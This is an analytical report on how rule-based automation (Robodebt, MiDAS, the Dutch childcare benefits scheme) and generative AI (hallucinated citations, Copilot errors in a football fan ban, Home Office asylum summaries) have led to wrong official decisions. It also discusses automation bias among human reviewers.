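### Should a false citation cancel a decision?

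These cases expose a disagreement about what appeal courts are for. James Mixon, a managing attorney at the California Court of Appeal, argues in *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map* (2026) that fabricated authority should be reversible error per se, which means that an appeal court would overturn the decision without requiring the appellant to show that the error affected the result.

His title refers to a traditional rule that an appeal court can uphold a correct decision even if the trial judge gave the wrong reasons for it. The rule compares the judge to a drunk coachman who takes the wrong road but still gets his passengers home. Mixon replies that an appeal court cannot review how a judge reached a decision if it rests on cases that do not exist, because there is no real legal reasoning to examine.

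Automatic reversal also spares appellants from having to prove what the judge would have done without the false case, which is often impossible. It gives the winning side a reason to check a ruling for false citations straight away, since it could otherwise lose the ruling years later.

The opposing view is that courts exist to decide disputes correctly, and that a new hearing is a waste if it leads to the same result. The High Court in Andhra Pradesh took this approach, which also underlies the doctrine of harmless error. Automatic reversal can hurt people who did nothing wrong, such as a creditor who has already waited years for payment. It may also reward a party who notices a false citation in a draft order, says nothing, and uses it to get a second chance after losing.

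Forfeiture deals with this last problem, as the California dog case shows, but it makes sense only if the party had a real opportunity to object. Torres's lawyer wrote the draft and could have checked it. If the tribunal found the cases itself, as the bank says, Singh had no such opportunity before it ruled. She could have complained in her first appeal, but the Supreme Court's judgment does not record whether she did, and it does not discuss forfeiture.

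Courts also disagree about who should verify citations. The California Court of Appeal says that judges and parties must both verify the citations in every order. The Supreme Court of India calls a judge's reliance on false cases a serious lapse, but also says it would be a hardship if courts had to verify every judgment a lawyer cites. If judges cannot realistically do this, automatic reversal is harder to justify because it would put many more decisions at risk.

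### One example under both rules

We can test the two positions on the deposit case from earlier in this report. A landlord kept $700 of a tenant's deposit. The invented statute requires him to pay her double that amount unless he proves he mailed a list of damage by 1 July. His letter is dated 28 June but postmarked 5 July. The judge awards the tenant $1,400.

Now suppose the judge's clerk used AI to draft the ruling, and the ruling cites a nonexistent case. The table shows how each rule would work in three versions of the facts.

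| What happened | If a false citation always cancels the decision | If a correct result stands |
|---|---|---|
| The false case is cited for the tenant's right to sue, which nobody disputes. | The tenant loses her award and waits for a new decision. | She keeps the $1,400. |
| The false case says that a postmark is conclusive proof of the posting date. There is no other evidence of when the landlord posted the letter. | The tenant loses her award and waits for a new decision. | She keeps the $1,400, because the landlord has not proved that he posted the list in time. |
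| The false case says the same about postmarks, but a neighbour testifies that he saw the landlord post the letter on 28 June. The judge treats the postmark as conclusive and does not decide whether to believe the neighbour. | The court must decide the case again. | The appeal court cannot know whether the result is correct, so the court should also decide the case again. |

The two rules lead to the same outcome when there is a neighbour. His evidence could win the case for the landlord, and no judge has assessed it. An appeal court normally does not hear witnesses, so it should not guess whether he is truthful.

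In the case without the neighbour, automatically reversing the ruling would make the tenant wait for money that the statute plainly gives her. The clerk's mistake did not affect what she was owed, and she could not have prevented it. It is better here to let the award stand and correct the text of the ruling.

But protecting correct results works only if the appeal court can tell these situations apart. Suppose nobody recorded the hearing and the written ruling does not mention the neighbour. An appeal court that reads only the ruling will see a late postmark and no evidence against it. It may uphold the award because it looks correct, although the landlord had a witness who could have changed the result. Mixon's concern about the false map is strongest in cases like this.

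A compromise would be to presume that a false citation on a disputed point affected the decision, unless the winning side proves otherwise. In the deposit case, the tenant could do this by showing from the record that the postmark was the only evidence. Without a record of the hearing, she would have to accept a new decision. The Georgia divorce ruling comes close to this approach, because once the court saw the false cases, it stopped presuming that the trial judge had followed the law. The same reasoning could apply to invented facts, which the Indian rule seems to leave out.

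The consequences of a mistake also depend on what the appeal court orders. If the evidence is complete and only the legal reasoning is false, the trial judge can write a new ruling without another hearing, as in Payne's case. If the judge ignored evidence or applied the wrong legal test, the same judge may rewrite the ruling only to defend the old result. The Fresno court avoided this by sending the case to a different judge. For the landlord with a witness, a new ruling would be fair only if a judge decided whether the neighbour was telling the truth.

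## How did rule-based automation produce false debts and fraud findings?

A wrong rule in software can do more damage than one caseworker's mistake and be harder to spot. Suppose holiday pay doesn't count as income for a benefit, but one caseworker counts it and gets 40 files wrong in a year. Her colleagues handle it correctly, so a supervisor who compares her files with theirs can spot the difference. If a programmer builds the same mistake into the agency's software, every claimant with holiday pay gets the wrong amount, and the agency has no correct files to compare with theirs.

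Caseworkers can also share a mistake, for example if their manual is wrong. But they can handle only a limited number of files, and any one caseworker may notice a result that makes no sense and stop. A program can send out thousands of demands before an official reads any of them.

### How Robodebt created false debts

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments. It began as a pilot in 2015 and ended in June 2020, according to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), a speech by the judge who then headed the tribunal for benefit appeals. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office held yearly figures from employers. Robodebt's software divided the yearly figure evenly between fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

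Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses her job, then claims benefits for 13 fortnights while earning nothing. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. The software averages this over 26 fortnights, giving A$1,000 for each. She truthfully reported no income while on benefits, but she now appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of those fortnights.

The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. In this simplified example, she received A$500 a fortnight, and the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100.

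| Per fortnight | While working | While on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income according to the software | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit the software would allow | None claimed | A$50 |
| False overpayment | None | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the false overpayment comes to A$5,850. Robodebt also added a 10 percent "recovery fee" on the assumption that the recipient was at fault, so she is billed A$6,435 when she owes nothing.

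The average is too low for the fortnights in which she worked, but she claimed no benefits then, so the errors do not cancel out. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, Peter Whiteford, a professor who had warned about averaging in 2017, recalled thinking at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year. It can also work for someone employed for part of the year, because the software often used the employment dates the employer supplied, according to passages from the official inquiry reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. If the woman's employer had given the exact 13 fortnights, the software would have calculated A$2,000 for each and found no debt. If the employer listed the whole year, she would get a false debt. A casual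 worker with irregular shifts could get one even if the dates were right.

### Why recipients had to disprove the debt

Before Robodebt, a mismatch between tax and benefit records was a reason to investigate. A compliance officer examined the file and could require the employer to supply information. Officials sometimes averaged a person's income, but usually with that person's agreement and with other evidence that the pay had been regular, according to a summary of the inquiry's findings released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

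Under Robodebt, the department sent the recipient an income figure and told her to explain online why it differed from the income she had reported. If she did not reply, or the department rejected her explanation, the software averaged her income and created a debt.

This moved the burden of proof from the department to recipients, who had to show that they had not been overpaid, sometimes in connection with a job they had left five years earlier. The woman in the example would need old payslips or bank statements that nobody had told her to keep. The department could have used its legal powers to get the same records from her employer.

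Robodebt treated a person's failure to reply as if it confirmed that she had earned A$1,000 in a particular fortnight. But she may not have replied because she had moved house, lost her payslips or not understood the letter, none of which is evidence that she earned that amount.

Staff could not always correct the system's errors. In January 2017 a worker at Centrelink, the Australian benefits service, told a journalist that the system could count the same income twice if it misidentified an employer. According to a summary of the complaint reproduced by Self Employed Australia, officers were also not allowed to check the software's results against evidence people had already supplied. The government publicly dismissed the claims as incorrect, although the department had found it necessary to introduce a manual check.

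Debt collection was also largely automatic. If a current recipient did not arrange repayment within 28 days of the debt notice, the department deducted money from her benefits. It could also take money from former recipients' tax refunds and bank accounts, and software generated the great majority of the orders to do so. A recipient could therefore start paying a false debt before an official had looked at her case.

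### What officials knew

The Department of Human Services ran the benefits system and designed Robodebt, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy. In 2014 Human Services compared debts based on averaging with debts that staff had calculated manually. Just over 95 percent of them differed, according to the summary from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. That figure does not measure the size of the differences, but it should have stopped the department from using averages as proof. The inquiry later concluded from the pilot results that about 60 percent of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate.

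Lawyers at Social Services also warned in December 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation, which required the department to use the income a person had actually received in each fortnight. An official repeated the warning in January 2015. Human Services responded by removing references to averaging from its proposal. The paper that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said there would be "no change to how income is assessed".

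The scheme attracted heavy public criticism at the end of 2016, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. In April 2017 he concluded that the scheme complied with the law. But the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. It also found that Mark Withnell of Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officials while the two departments were preparing the proposal in 2015. The commission classed both officials' conduct as serious corruption, but cleared four other people and said it lacked the admissible evidence to prove a crime.

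The failed investigation mattered because about four-fifths of the scheme's reviews came after the criticism had become public. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 in later versions of the scheme. These are reviews, not debts, and some people may have had more than one.

### Why 431 tribunal decisions did not stop it

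People could challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace the department's decision with its own. Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal's first level questioned the use of averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in the circumstances in around 114, according to Kyrou.

In March 2017 Professor Terry Carney, a tribunal member, held that averaging could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law. He had asked the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written reply did not answer two of his questions. Its lawyers then found no grounds for an appeal.

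The person in Carney's case won, but the software kept applying the same rule to everyone else. First-level hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish the decisions, so other recipients could not cite them. In later cases, the department did not tell the tribunal about Carney's ruling. It kept using averaging because not every tribunal member had rejected it.

An appeal by the department would have led to a second hearing and usually a published decision. In May 2018 an official recommended against an appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". By accepting individual losses, the department protected the rule on which all the other debts depended. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* notes the inquiry's conclusion that the government could have avoided much of the hardship by following the tribunal's decisions or testing them in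 court.

The inquiry knew of several people who had died by suicide after being accused of owing money under the scheme. It found that these deaths may have led to internal reviews of their individual files, but not to a wider review of how the department created debts.

### Refunds and compensation

The government's chief legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, said in September 2019 that aspects of averaging were unlawful, and the government soon stopped using averages as the only basis for a debt. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion, according to the inquiry's report. *Accountability and justice*, which called for the inquiry, gives similar figures and estimates that the scheme created debts for about 433,000 people, which works out at roughly A$4,000 each.

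The refunds were easier to arrange because the error was uniform. It took the government four years to accept that the rule was wrong, but it could then identify everyone affected and cancel their debts together. If hundreds of caseworkers had each made different mistakes, somebody would have had to reopen every file.

In 2021 a class action led to a settlement of A$112 million. The claimants' lawyers later reopened the case, using evidence from the inquiry that was not available in 2021. On 23 June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 people, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The average payment would be A$3,800. With other costs, the new settlement totals A$548.5 million.

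The payments are due before the end of 2026, and the government plans a law to exempt them from tax and from the income tests for benefits (AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). Without this law, compensation for a false debt could reduce a person's current benefits. The company that financed the class action has gone to the appeals court over its own payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

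### How MiDAS turned a mismatch into fraud

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). Besides debt claims, which were Robodebt's main output, MiDAS produced findings that people had lied to get benefits.

MiDAS compared what claimants had told the agency with what employers had reported. According to lawsuits against the state, it also used a form of averaging. Suppose a man earns $1,300 a week for the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses his job and claims benefits for the remaining seven. His employer reports $7,800 for the quarter. If the software spreads this evenly, it attributes $600 to him every week, including the seven for which he correctly reported no earnings.

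The system then sent the claimant a questionnaire with a ten-day deadline. One question asked whether he had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they no longer claimed benefits. If the claimant did not answer in time, MiDAS could find him guilty of fraud without any official considering his case.

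This process treats conflicting records, a claimant's mistake and fraud as the same thing. Conflicting records show only that one of them may be wrong. Even if the claimant's record is wrong, he may have made an honest mistake. To find fraud, the agency needs evidence that he meant to deceive it, and an unanswered questionnaire is not such evidence.

When the agency found fraud, it could demand the benefits back, add a penalty of up to four times that amount and charge interest. Claimants had 30 days to protest, but many first learned of the finding when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages, after the deadline had passed. The agency could easily have mistaken the lack of protests for a sign that its findings were right.

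The agency later reviewed 40,195 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and found that about 85 percent were wrong. In an earlier review of 22,427 automated findings, 93 percent were wrong. These rates cover only the finding of fraud, so some of the claimants may still have received too much money by mistake.

Staff had been involved in another 22,589 fraud findings, and about 44 percent of those were also wrong. That error rate is still bad, but it is lower, which suggests that human involvement helped. It does not prove this, because the agency may have sent different kinds of cases to its staff.

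In 2015 Grant Bauserman and two other claimants sued the agency for taking their money without a fair procedure. People who sue the state of Michigan for such harm must give notice within six months, and the first dispute in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* was about when this period began. The state argued that it began when the agency issued its fraud finding, which would have excluded people who learned of the finding only when they lost money.

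The Michigan Supreme Court disagreed in 2019. It held that the period began when the state took a person's property, so two of the three claimants had acted in time. In 2022 it ruled 4–3 that the claimants could seek damages for violations of their due process rights under the state constitution. That October, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle the lawsuit, seven years after it began.

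### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud or made them repay far too much. Its risk-scoring model was only one of the causes, though people often call this an algorithm scandal.

From 2013, the tax authority used the model to give each application a risk score. The model was trained on past cases, so it was not rule-based automation like Robodebt. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which exposed foreign parents to more scrutiny. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores without being told why the scores were high. An official who expects fraud but doesn't know why an application was flagged may treat any missing document as confirmation.

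The tax authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law, not the model, determined how much a parent had to repay. If a parent received €10,000 in a year and could not prove that she had paid €100 of her own share of the childcare costs, she could have to return the full €10,000. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. Officials also labelled parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders on little evidence and refused them affordable repayment plans.

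Officials also suspected some parents without using the model. In one investigation, they stopped the benefits of about 300 families because the families used the same childminding agency. The tax authority would have discriminated less in choosing whom to check if the model had been perfectly fair, but the parents it checked would still have faced ruinous demands for small mistakes. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

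### Was the software to blame?

Defenders of automation can argue that these were failures of policy and management. Robodebt's software calculated the average correctly, but people chose to treat it as proof, ignored legal advice and misled those who asked questions. In its official response, the Australian government similarly blamed ministers above all, along with serious failings in the public service, and said the scheme "was not an innocent mistake".

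This defence is largely right about the cause. The department could have used the same software but sent each mismatch to an officer, and demanded no money until someone had checked the payslips. The woman in the example would then have owed nothing. The Dutch case supports the defence even more strongly, because the harshest part of the system was a legal interpretation that officials could have applied without software.

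But the software let a bad policy reach far more people. Before Robodebt, officers had reviewed about 20,000 files with mismatches for each year. The new scheme started with 866,857 possible overpayments from three years. The inquiry found that the expected savings depended on conducting most reviews entirely online. Without automation, the department would have had to hire many more officers or pursue far fewer people, and some officers would probably have noticed that the debts made no sense.

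Even if managers are to blame, replacing them may not be enough. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the official inquiry, made recommendations about both managers and the system. It recommended that agencies publish their software's rules so that independent experts could examine them, and it proposed a body to audit automated decisions. It also said that agencies should normally stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it. This would have limited the damage from Robodebt, but only for people who knew they could object.

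Testing software against its specification does not reveal whether the specification itself is wrong, so better technical testing would not have been enough. A more useful test is to run the rule on cases that experienced staff have already decided and investigate every difference. Human Services made this comparison in 2014, before Robodebt began, and went ahead even though more than 95 percent of the results differed.

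## Have generative tools led officials to wrong decisions?

Officials in Britain and India have relied on false text that AI wrote or probably wrote, but it is harder to show that this text led them to the wrong decision. Robodebt and MiDAS created debts or fraud findings themselves, so their faulty rules directly produced wrong results. A generative tool such as ChatGPT usually only supplies text to an official, who may also have other reasons for the decision.

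### The football match that never took place

On 6 November 2025 the English club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham with no Maccabi supporters in the stadium. Three weeks earlier, the city council's safety advisory group had followed a recommendation from West Midlands Police and advised against giving them tickets.

The police had planned for the supporters to attend. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by British MPs, the police changed their minds because of violence around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam a year earlier. Some of the force's main claims about Amsterdam came from a query to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The MPs saw evidence that nobody had authorised its use.

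Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, examined the force's evidence. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) lists eight inaccuracies in a police report to the advisory group. One was the claim that Maccabi had last played in Britain on 9 November 2023, against West Ham United, in a match that never took place. An interviewee told the inspectors that this was "an AI hallucination" from a Copilot search.

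The order of events matters for deciding whether the false material affected the ban.

| Date in 2025 | What the police told the advisory group | Known material from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October | A spoken briefing, which Cooke found largely accurate | None |
| 10 October | A letter with false or exaggerated claims about Amsterdam | Some of the claims |
| 16 October | A spoken briefing without the letter's errors, after which the group advised the ban | None |
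| 24 October | A written report that repeated errors from the letter and added others | The West Ham match and some claims about Amsterdam |

The West Ham match cannot have caused the original ban, because it was first mentioned eight days later. But the group's chair had promised "a wholly fresh consideration" based on the new report, so the error may have helped to keep the ban in place.

The letter of 10 October is more important. The day before, the chair had asked the police for a clearer rationale because someone had challenged the proposal to exclude the fans. The police replied with claims that came partly from an AI search. They left these claims out of the briefing on 16 October, but Cooke points out that the commanders would still have had them in mind when they recommended the ban.

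The police also had grounds for concern, because they expected large protests and had intelligence that some local people were planning to "arm themselves". Not every error came from Copilot. The report of 24 October said that 5,000 officers had been deployed in Amsterdam. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that the figure was 1,200 and that they had mentioned 5,000 officers in connection with a match in Paris.

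The report also accused Maccabi fans of throwing members of the public into a river. According to the Dutch police, the person thrown in was a Maccabi supporter, and the attackers were apparently pro-Palestinian. West Midlands Police had reviewed official Dutch reports that confirmed this.

Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, had influenced the force's advice. The AI material therefore probably made an existing case look stronger, and the police might have recommended the ban without it.

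Two checks could have caught the errors. The force has a dedicated intelligence structure, but some of the material in the 24 October report never passed through it, and the officer in charge of intelligence did not help prepare the report. The advisory group could also have questioned the police's account of Amsterdam, since the events there were on public record. The MPs found that the group did not challenge the police enough.

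The force was also slow to admit the source of the West Ham error. Chief Constable Craig Guildford told MPs on 1 December that it came from "social media scraping", and on 6 January that his force did not use AI. Six days later he wrote that the error had come from Copilot. The MPs accepted that he had not intended to mislead them, but said others in the force had known before the January hearing.

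Guildford retired that month. In August, the police misconduct watchdog, the IOPC (2026), said it was investigating him, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

### A tax assessment with three nonexistent rulings

KMG Wires, an Indian company, declared an income of 30.9 million rupees for the assessment year 2023–24. In March 2025 the tax department raised the figure to 279.1 million, and the company challenged this in the Bombay High Court. Taxheal's *HC Quashes Assessment Order for Ignoring Supplier’s Reply and Denying Hearing* (2025) reproduces the full judgment.

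Most of the increase, 226.6 million rupees, concerned loans from the company's directors. Indian tax officials can treat unexplained money credited to a company's books as income. The officer in this case added the loans' highest balance to the company's income, including money it already owed at the start of the year.

If a company owes its directors 10 million rupees at the start of the year and borrows another 2 million, its highest balance is 12 million, although only 2 million arrived that year. The officer cited three nonexistent decisions to justify counting the opening balance. KMG's lawyer said that several High Courts had ruled the other way.

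In October 2025 the court cancelled the assessment and the tax demand. The judges warned officials not to rely blindly on AI results, which suggests they thought AI had produced the citations. ThePrint's *HC quashes I-T assessment order, flags non-existent AI-generated case laws* treats AI's role as a fact, but the judgment does not establish it. The department conceded only that citing the missing rulings was an error, and the court said the department was responsible for explaining where they had come from.

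The amount of the assessment may have depended on the false rulings, because they supported counting the opening balance. But the assessment was also faulty because the officer had not warned the company about this addition or shown how he calculated it.

He had also added 21.6 million rupees for purchases from a supplier who, according to the assessment, had not answered the department's questions. But the supplier had confirmed the sales 19 days before the assessment, in a reply of about 100 pages, including supporting documents. The court could have cancelled the assessment for these reasons even if every citation had been real.

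KMG may have owed extra tax despite the cancellation. The department still defended both additions and said its inspectors had found no such supplier operating at the address given. The judges expressed no view on this and ordered a new assessment by the end of 2025.

They also told the officer to give KMG at least seven days' notice of any rulings he planned to rely on. This safeguard is useful because a taxpayer has a strong reason to look up the cases and can do so before the demand arrives. It would have exposed the three false rulings with little effort. But it helps less if the taxpayer cannot afford a lawyer or does not know how to search for a judgment.

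### AI summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office, the British ministry that decides asylum claims, uses AI to summarise interviews with applicants. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool turns transcripts, which can be 50 pages or longer, into short documents for the caseworkers who decide the claims. Another tool, Asylum Policy Search, finds and summarises official information about conditions in applicants' home countries.

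The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a test of the summaries in two offices during two eight-week periods in 2024. In the first period, 60 caseworkers used the tool and 15 worked without it. In the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. The records cover 334 cases in the group with the tool and 95 in the other group.

Caseworkers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32 percent. This implies that a review took about 49 minutes instead of 72. The Home Office tested the policy search tool separately and found that it saved an average of 37 minutes per case.

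Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed the 9 percent they found to be inaccurate or missing information. This protected the applicants, but the pilot therefore could not show whether caseworkers would notice a faulty summary.

The Home Office concluded that the summaries did not affect the quality of decisions. Its quality reviewers had approved a similar share of decisions in both groups, although the evaluation does not state how many decisions they reviewed. This result applies only to summaries that specialists had already approved. In interviews, caseworkers said the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but a caseworker who missed a fact because of a summary would not know they had missed it.

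The Home Office acknowledges that the pilot has other limits. It was too small to show whether the tool affected some groups of applicants differently, and the time savings are based on caseworkers' own records. The Home Office reports that 23 percent of users were not fully confident in the summaries, but only 26 people responded to the survey, so that is probably six people.

The Home Office recommended fixing the tool's limitations before a full rollout and evaluating it again afterwards. When an MP asked about the asylum tools' error rates in April 2026, Alex Norris answered for the Home Office with figures from the 2024 pilot (*Asylum*, 2026). The summary tool went into operation a week later.

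Results from live use appear to be worse than those from the pilot. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that the Home Office's own sample checks found a higher error rate than the pilot did, and that experts checked only 0.3 percent of the summaries produced between April and July 2026. The paper draws on letters from ministers and replies to freedom of information requests. Open Rights Group campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, so it has an interest in finding faults.

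*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of 203 summaries, about 22 percent, failed the Home Office's checks. The pilot's rate was 9 percent, but the checkers may have used a different standard.

Checking a small sample can be enough to estimate an error rate, but it does not stop most faulty summaries from reaching caseworkers. If experts check 0.3 percent of summaries, they see three in every 1,000. At the pilot's error rate, about 90 of those 1,000 would be faulty, and nearly all would reach a caseworker. At a rate of 22 percent, about 220 would be faulty.

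These figures do not measure how many decisions were wrong. A summary might fail a check because of a date that is irrelevant to the claim, and a caseworker who reads the transcript carefully may correct a more serious mistake.

Both tools were still in use in October 2026. The official inspector of borders and immigration has asked the Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for next year's inspections, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office has promised to publish updated evaluations.

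### Why a faulty summary is hard to spot

Someone who reads a summary instead of the file has nothing to compare the summary with. Suppose an asylum applicant says early in her interview that the police held her for two days in 2023 and released her. Forty pages later, she says they came to her mother's house last month to look for her. The summary mentions the arrest but not the visit.

Like the summary that left out the postmark in the deposit case, this one is true but incomplete. A caseworker who relies on it may conclude that the police have lost interest in the applicant, and refuse her claim. The caseworker would have to read the transcript to learn of the visit, and that takes up the time the tool was supposed to save.

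The summaries in the pilot did not show where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the tool simple, and some caseworkers said that this limited the time they saved. With references, a caseworker could more easily check the facts in a summary and correct, for example, a wrong year for the arrest. But references would not help the caseworker notice that the police visit was missing, because only facts included in the summary would have them.

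Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide a claim. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing co-written by an Open Rights Group campaigner, says that caseworkers do not have to check the summary against the original. Both statements can be true, since a caseworker can read a transcript without comparing it with the summary.

A faulty summary should do little harm if caseworkers always read the transcript carefully. But caseworkers in the pilot finished their reviews in about two-thirds of the usual time, so some may have read less closely. A more reassuring explanation is that they already knew the cases and used the summaries to refresh their memories, as some users described. A caseworker who interviewed the applicant might remember the visit to her mother's house, but a colleague who takes over the file would not.

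The Home Office's later quality checks may not catch the omission either. According to Norris, reviewers check whether the caseworker considered all the documents submitted to support the claim. A reviewer might say yes because the caseworker had opened the transcript, even if the decision overlooks what the applicant said on page 45.

The applicant cannot point out the missing visit either. According to Alsherif and Deen, the Home Office does not tell applicants that it uses AI in their cases, and applicants cannot see or correct the summaries.

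The Home Office could use closed cases to measure how often caseworkers miss such errors without putting any applicant at risk. It could remove an important fact from half of the summaries, then give caseworkers new to the cases a summary and the full transcript and ask them to decide each claim as usual. If those with the altered summaries refused more claims, the test would show that access to the transcript had not been enough to protect applicants.

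## How does automation bias affect human reviewers?

Automation bias makes people worse at catching a machine's mistakes. It takes two forms. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on wrong advice, for example by signing a draft order that puts a tenant's deadline two days too early. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Suppose a tool checks debt claims and gives no warning about one that the creditor filed after the time limit. A clerk who would have noticed the date without the tool approves the claim because she sees no warning.

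People miss errors even when they work without a machine, so a test of automation bias should compare reviewers who have a tool with similar reviewers who do not. A missed error is a sign of automation bias only if the reviewer would have caught it without the tool. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited debt cases from the Los Angeles court. In a sample of 92 requests for default judgment, six had defects that should have prevented a judgment, but the court granted all 92. Its staff made these mistakes without the AI tool that the researchers were developing.

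### Why people rely on wrong advice

Limited attention is one likely cause. The Los Angeles court's research attorneys have about four minutes to check each debt case against more than a dozen requirements. The files that Worledge and colleagues collected averaged 55 pages, too many to read carefully in that time, so a tool that points to three pages will largely determine what the reviewer reads.

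People also simplify decisions that involve many factors. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI advice to judges, describes an experiment on bail decisions in which a rule with only two factors best predicted what 75.5 percent of the participants decided. A machine's score could easily become one of those two factors.

A draft can influence even a reviewer who does not particularly trust it. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of people's judgements to shift towards the first number or answer they see. If a draft proposes a sentence of 24 months, the judge may look for reasons to depart from 24 instead of working out a sentence from the facts. Judges have shown this tendency in several experiments.

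The wording of a question can make the problem worse. In *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, Judge Schlegel warns that generative AI tends to build an argument for whatever conclusion the question implies. A judge who asks why she should refuse a request will get reasons to refuse it. If she has not yet read the file, she has little basis for questioning them.

Reviewers also come to trust a tool that is usually right. Suppose a tool makes a mistake in one of every 50 files, and a thorough check takes ten minutes. A caseworker would spend more than eight hours checking for each mistake she finds. She might understandably start to skim, but then nobody protects the claimant whose file contains the mistake.

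A chatbot's stated confidence is a poor guide to when its answer needs checking. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three chatbots on 60 cases in Indian contract law, parts of which had changed. Meta AI gave wrong answers with high confidence in 31.7 percent of the cases, compared with 15.0 percent for Perplexity and 6.7 percent for ChatGPT. Meta AI's self-rated confidence averaged 9.1 out of 10.

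Fear of blame may also discourage reviewers from overriding a system. If a judge releases a defendant whom a formula rated high-risk and he commits a crime, people will ask why she ignored the warning, but if she detains him because of a wrong score, the mistake stays hidden. This explanation is plausible but hard to test in a laboratory, where participants do not risk their jobs.

People can also rely on a machine too little, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites evidence that people rely less on a system after seeing it make the same mistake repeatedly. An agency cannot solve the problem just by encouraging overrides, because a reviewer who rejects every recommendation also rejects the correct ones.

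### How researchers measure automation bias

The simplest measure is how often reviewers agree with the machine, as in Nevada's contract for AI-drafted benefit rulings, but a high agreement rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers catch errors. A reviewer who accepts 95 of 100 recommendations has done her job perfectly if the machine was wrong in five cases and she rejected exactly those five. If it was wrong in 20, she accepted at least 15 mistakes.

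When the decision is a number, researchers can measure how far the advice moved it:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a judge first considers a sentence of 12 months. A tool recommends 24, and she settles on 18. The weight of advice is (18 − 12) / (24 − 12) = 0.5, so she moved halfway towards the recommendation. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The formula works only if she records her first view before seeing the advice and the advice differs from that view.

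Weight of advice measures how far a recommendation moves a decision, but not whether the move was justified. If the tool recommended 24 months because it counted a conviction that belongs to someone else, the judge added six months for no valid reason. If it counted a real conviction that she had overlooked, moving towards 24 may have been right. Averages can also mislead, because a judge who ignores all advice and one who adopts all of it have an average weight of 0.5, although neither weighed the advice against the facts.

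The most informative test of automation bias is how people respond when the machine's advice is wrong. Researchers give two groups the same cases but show only one group the advice, which includes some mistakes. If that group makes more errors in the cases with mistaken advice, the difference measures the harm from following it. To test for errors of omission, researchers can leave some defects unflagged and count how many of them each group finds.

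### Errors that remain after the machine is gone

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested 169 psychology students. The students looked at 60 pictures of invented tissue samples with dark and light cells and decided whether each patient had a fictitious disease. The diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. About half also saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI system.

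The recommendation was correct for 50 pictures and wrong for the other ten, all of which had the same 40/60 mix of colours. The first ten recommendations were all correct, so the students had time to develop some trust in the system. Students who received recommendations misclassified an average of 2.21 of the ten pictures with wrong recommendations, compared with 0.69 for students working alone. The wrong advice roughly tripled the number of errors, even though the students could see the correct answer in the picture.

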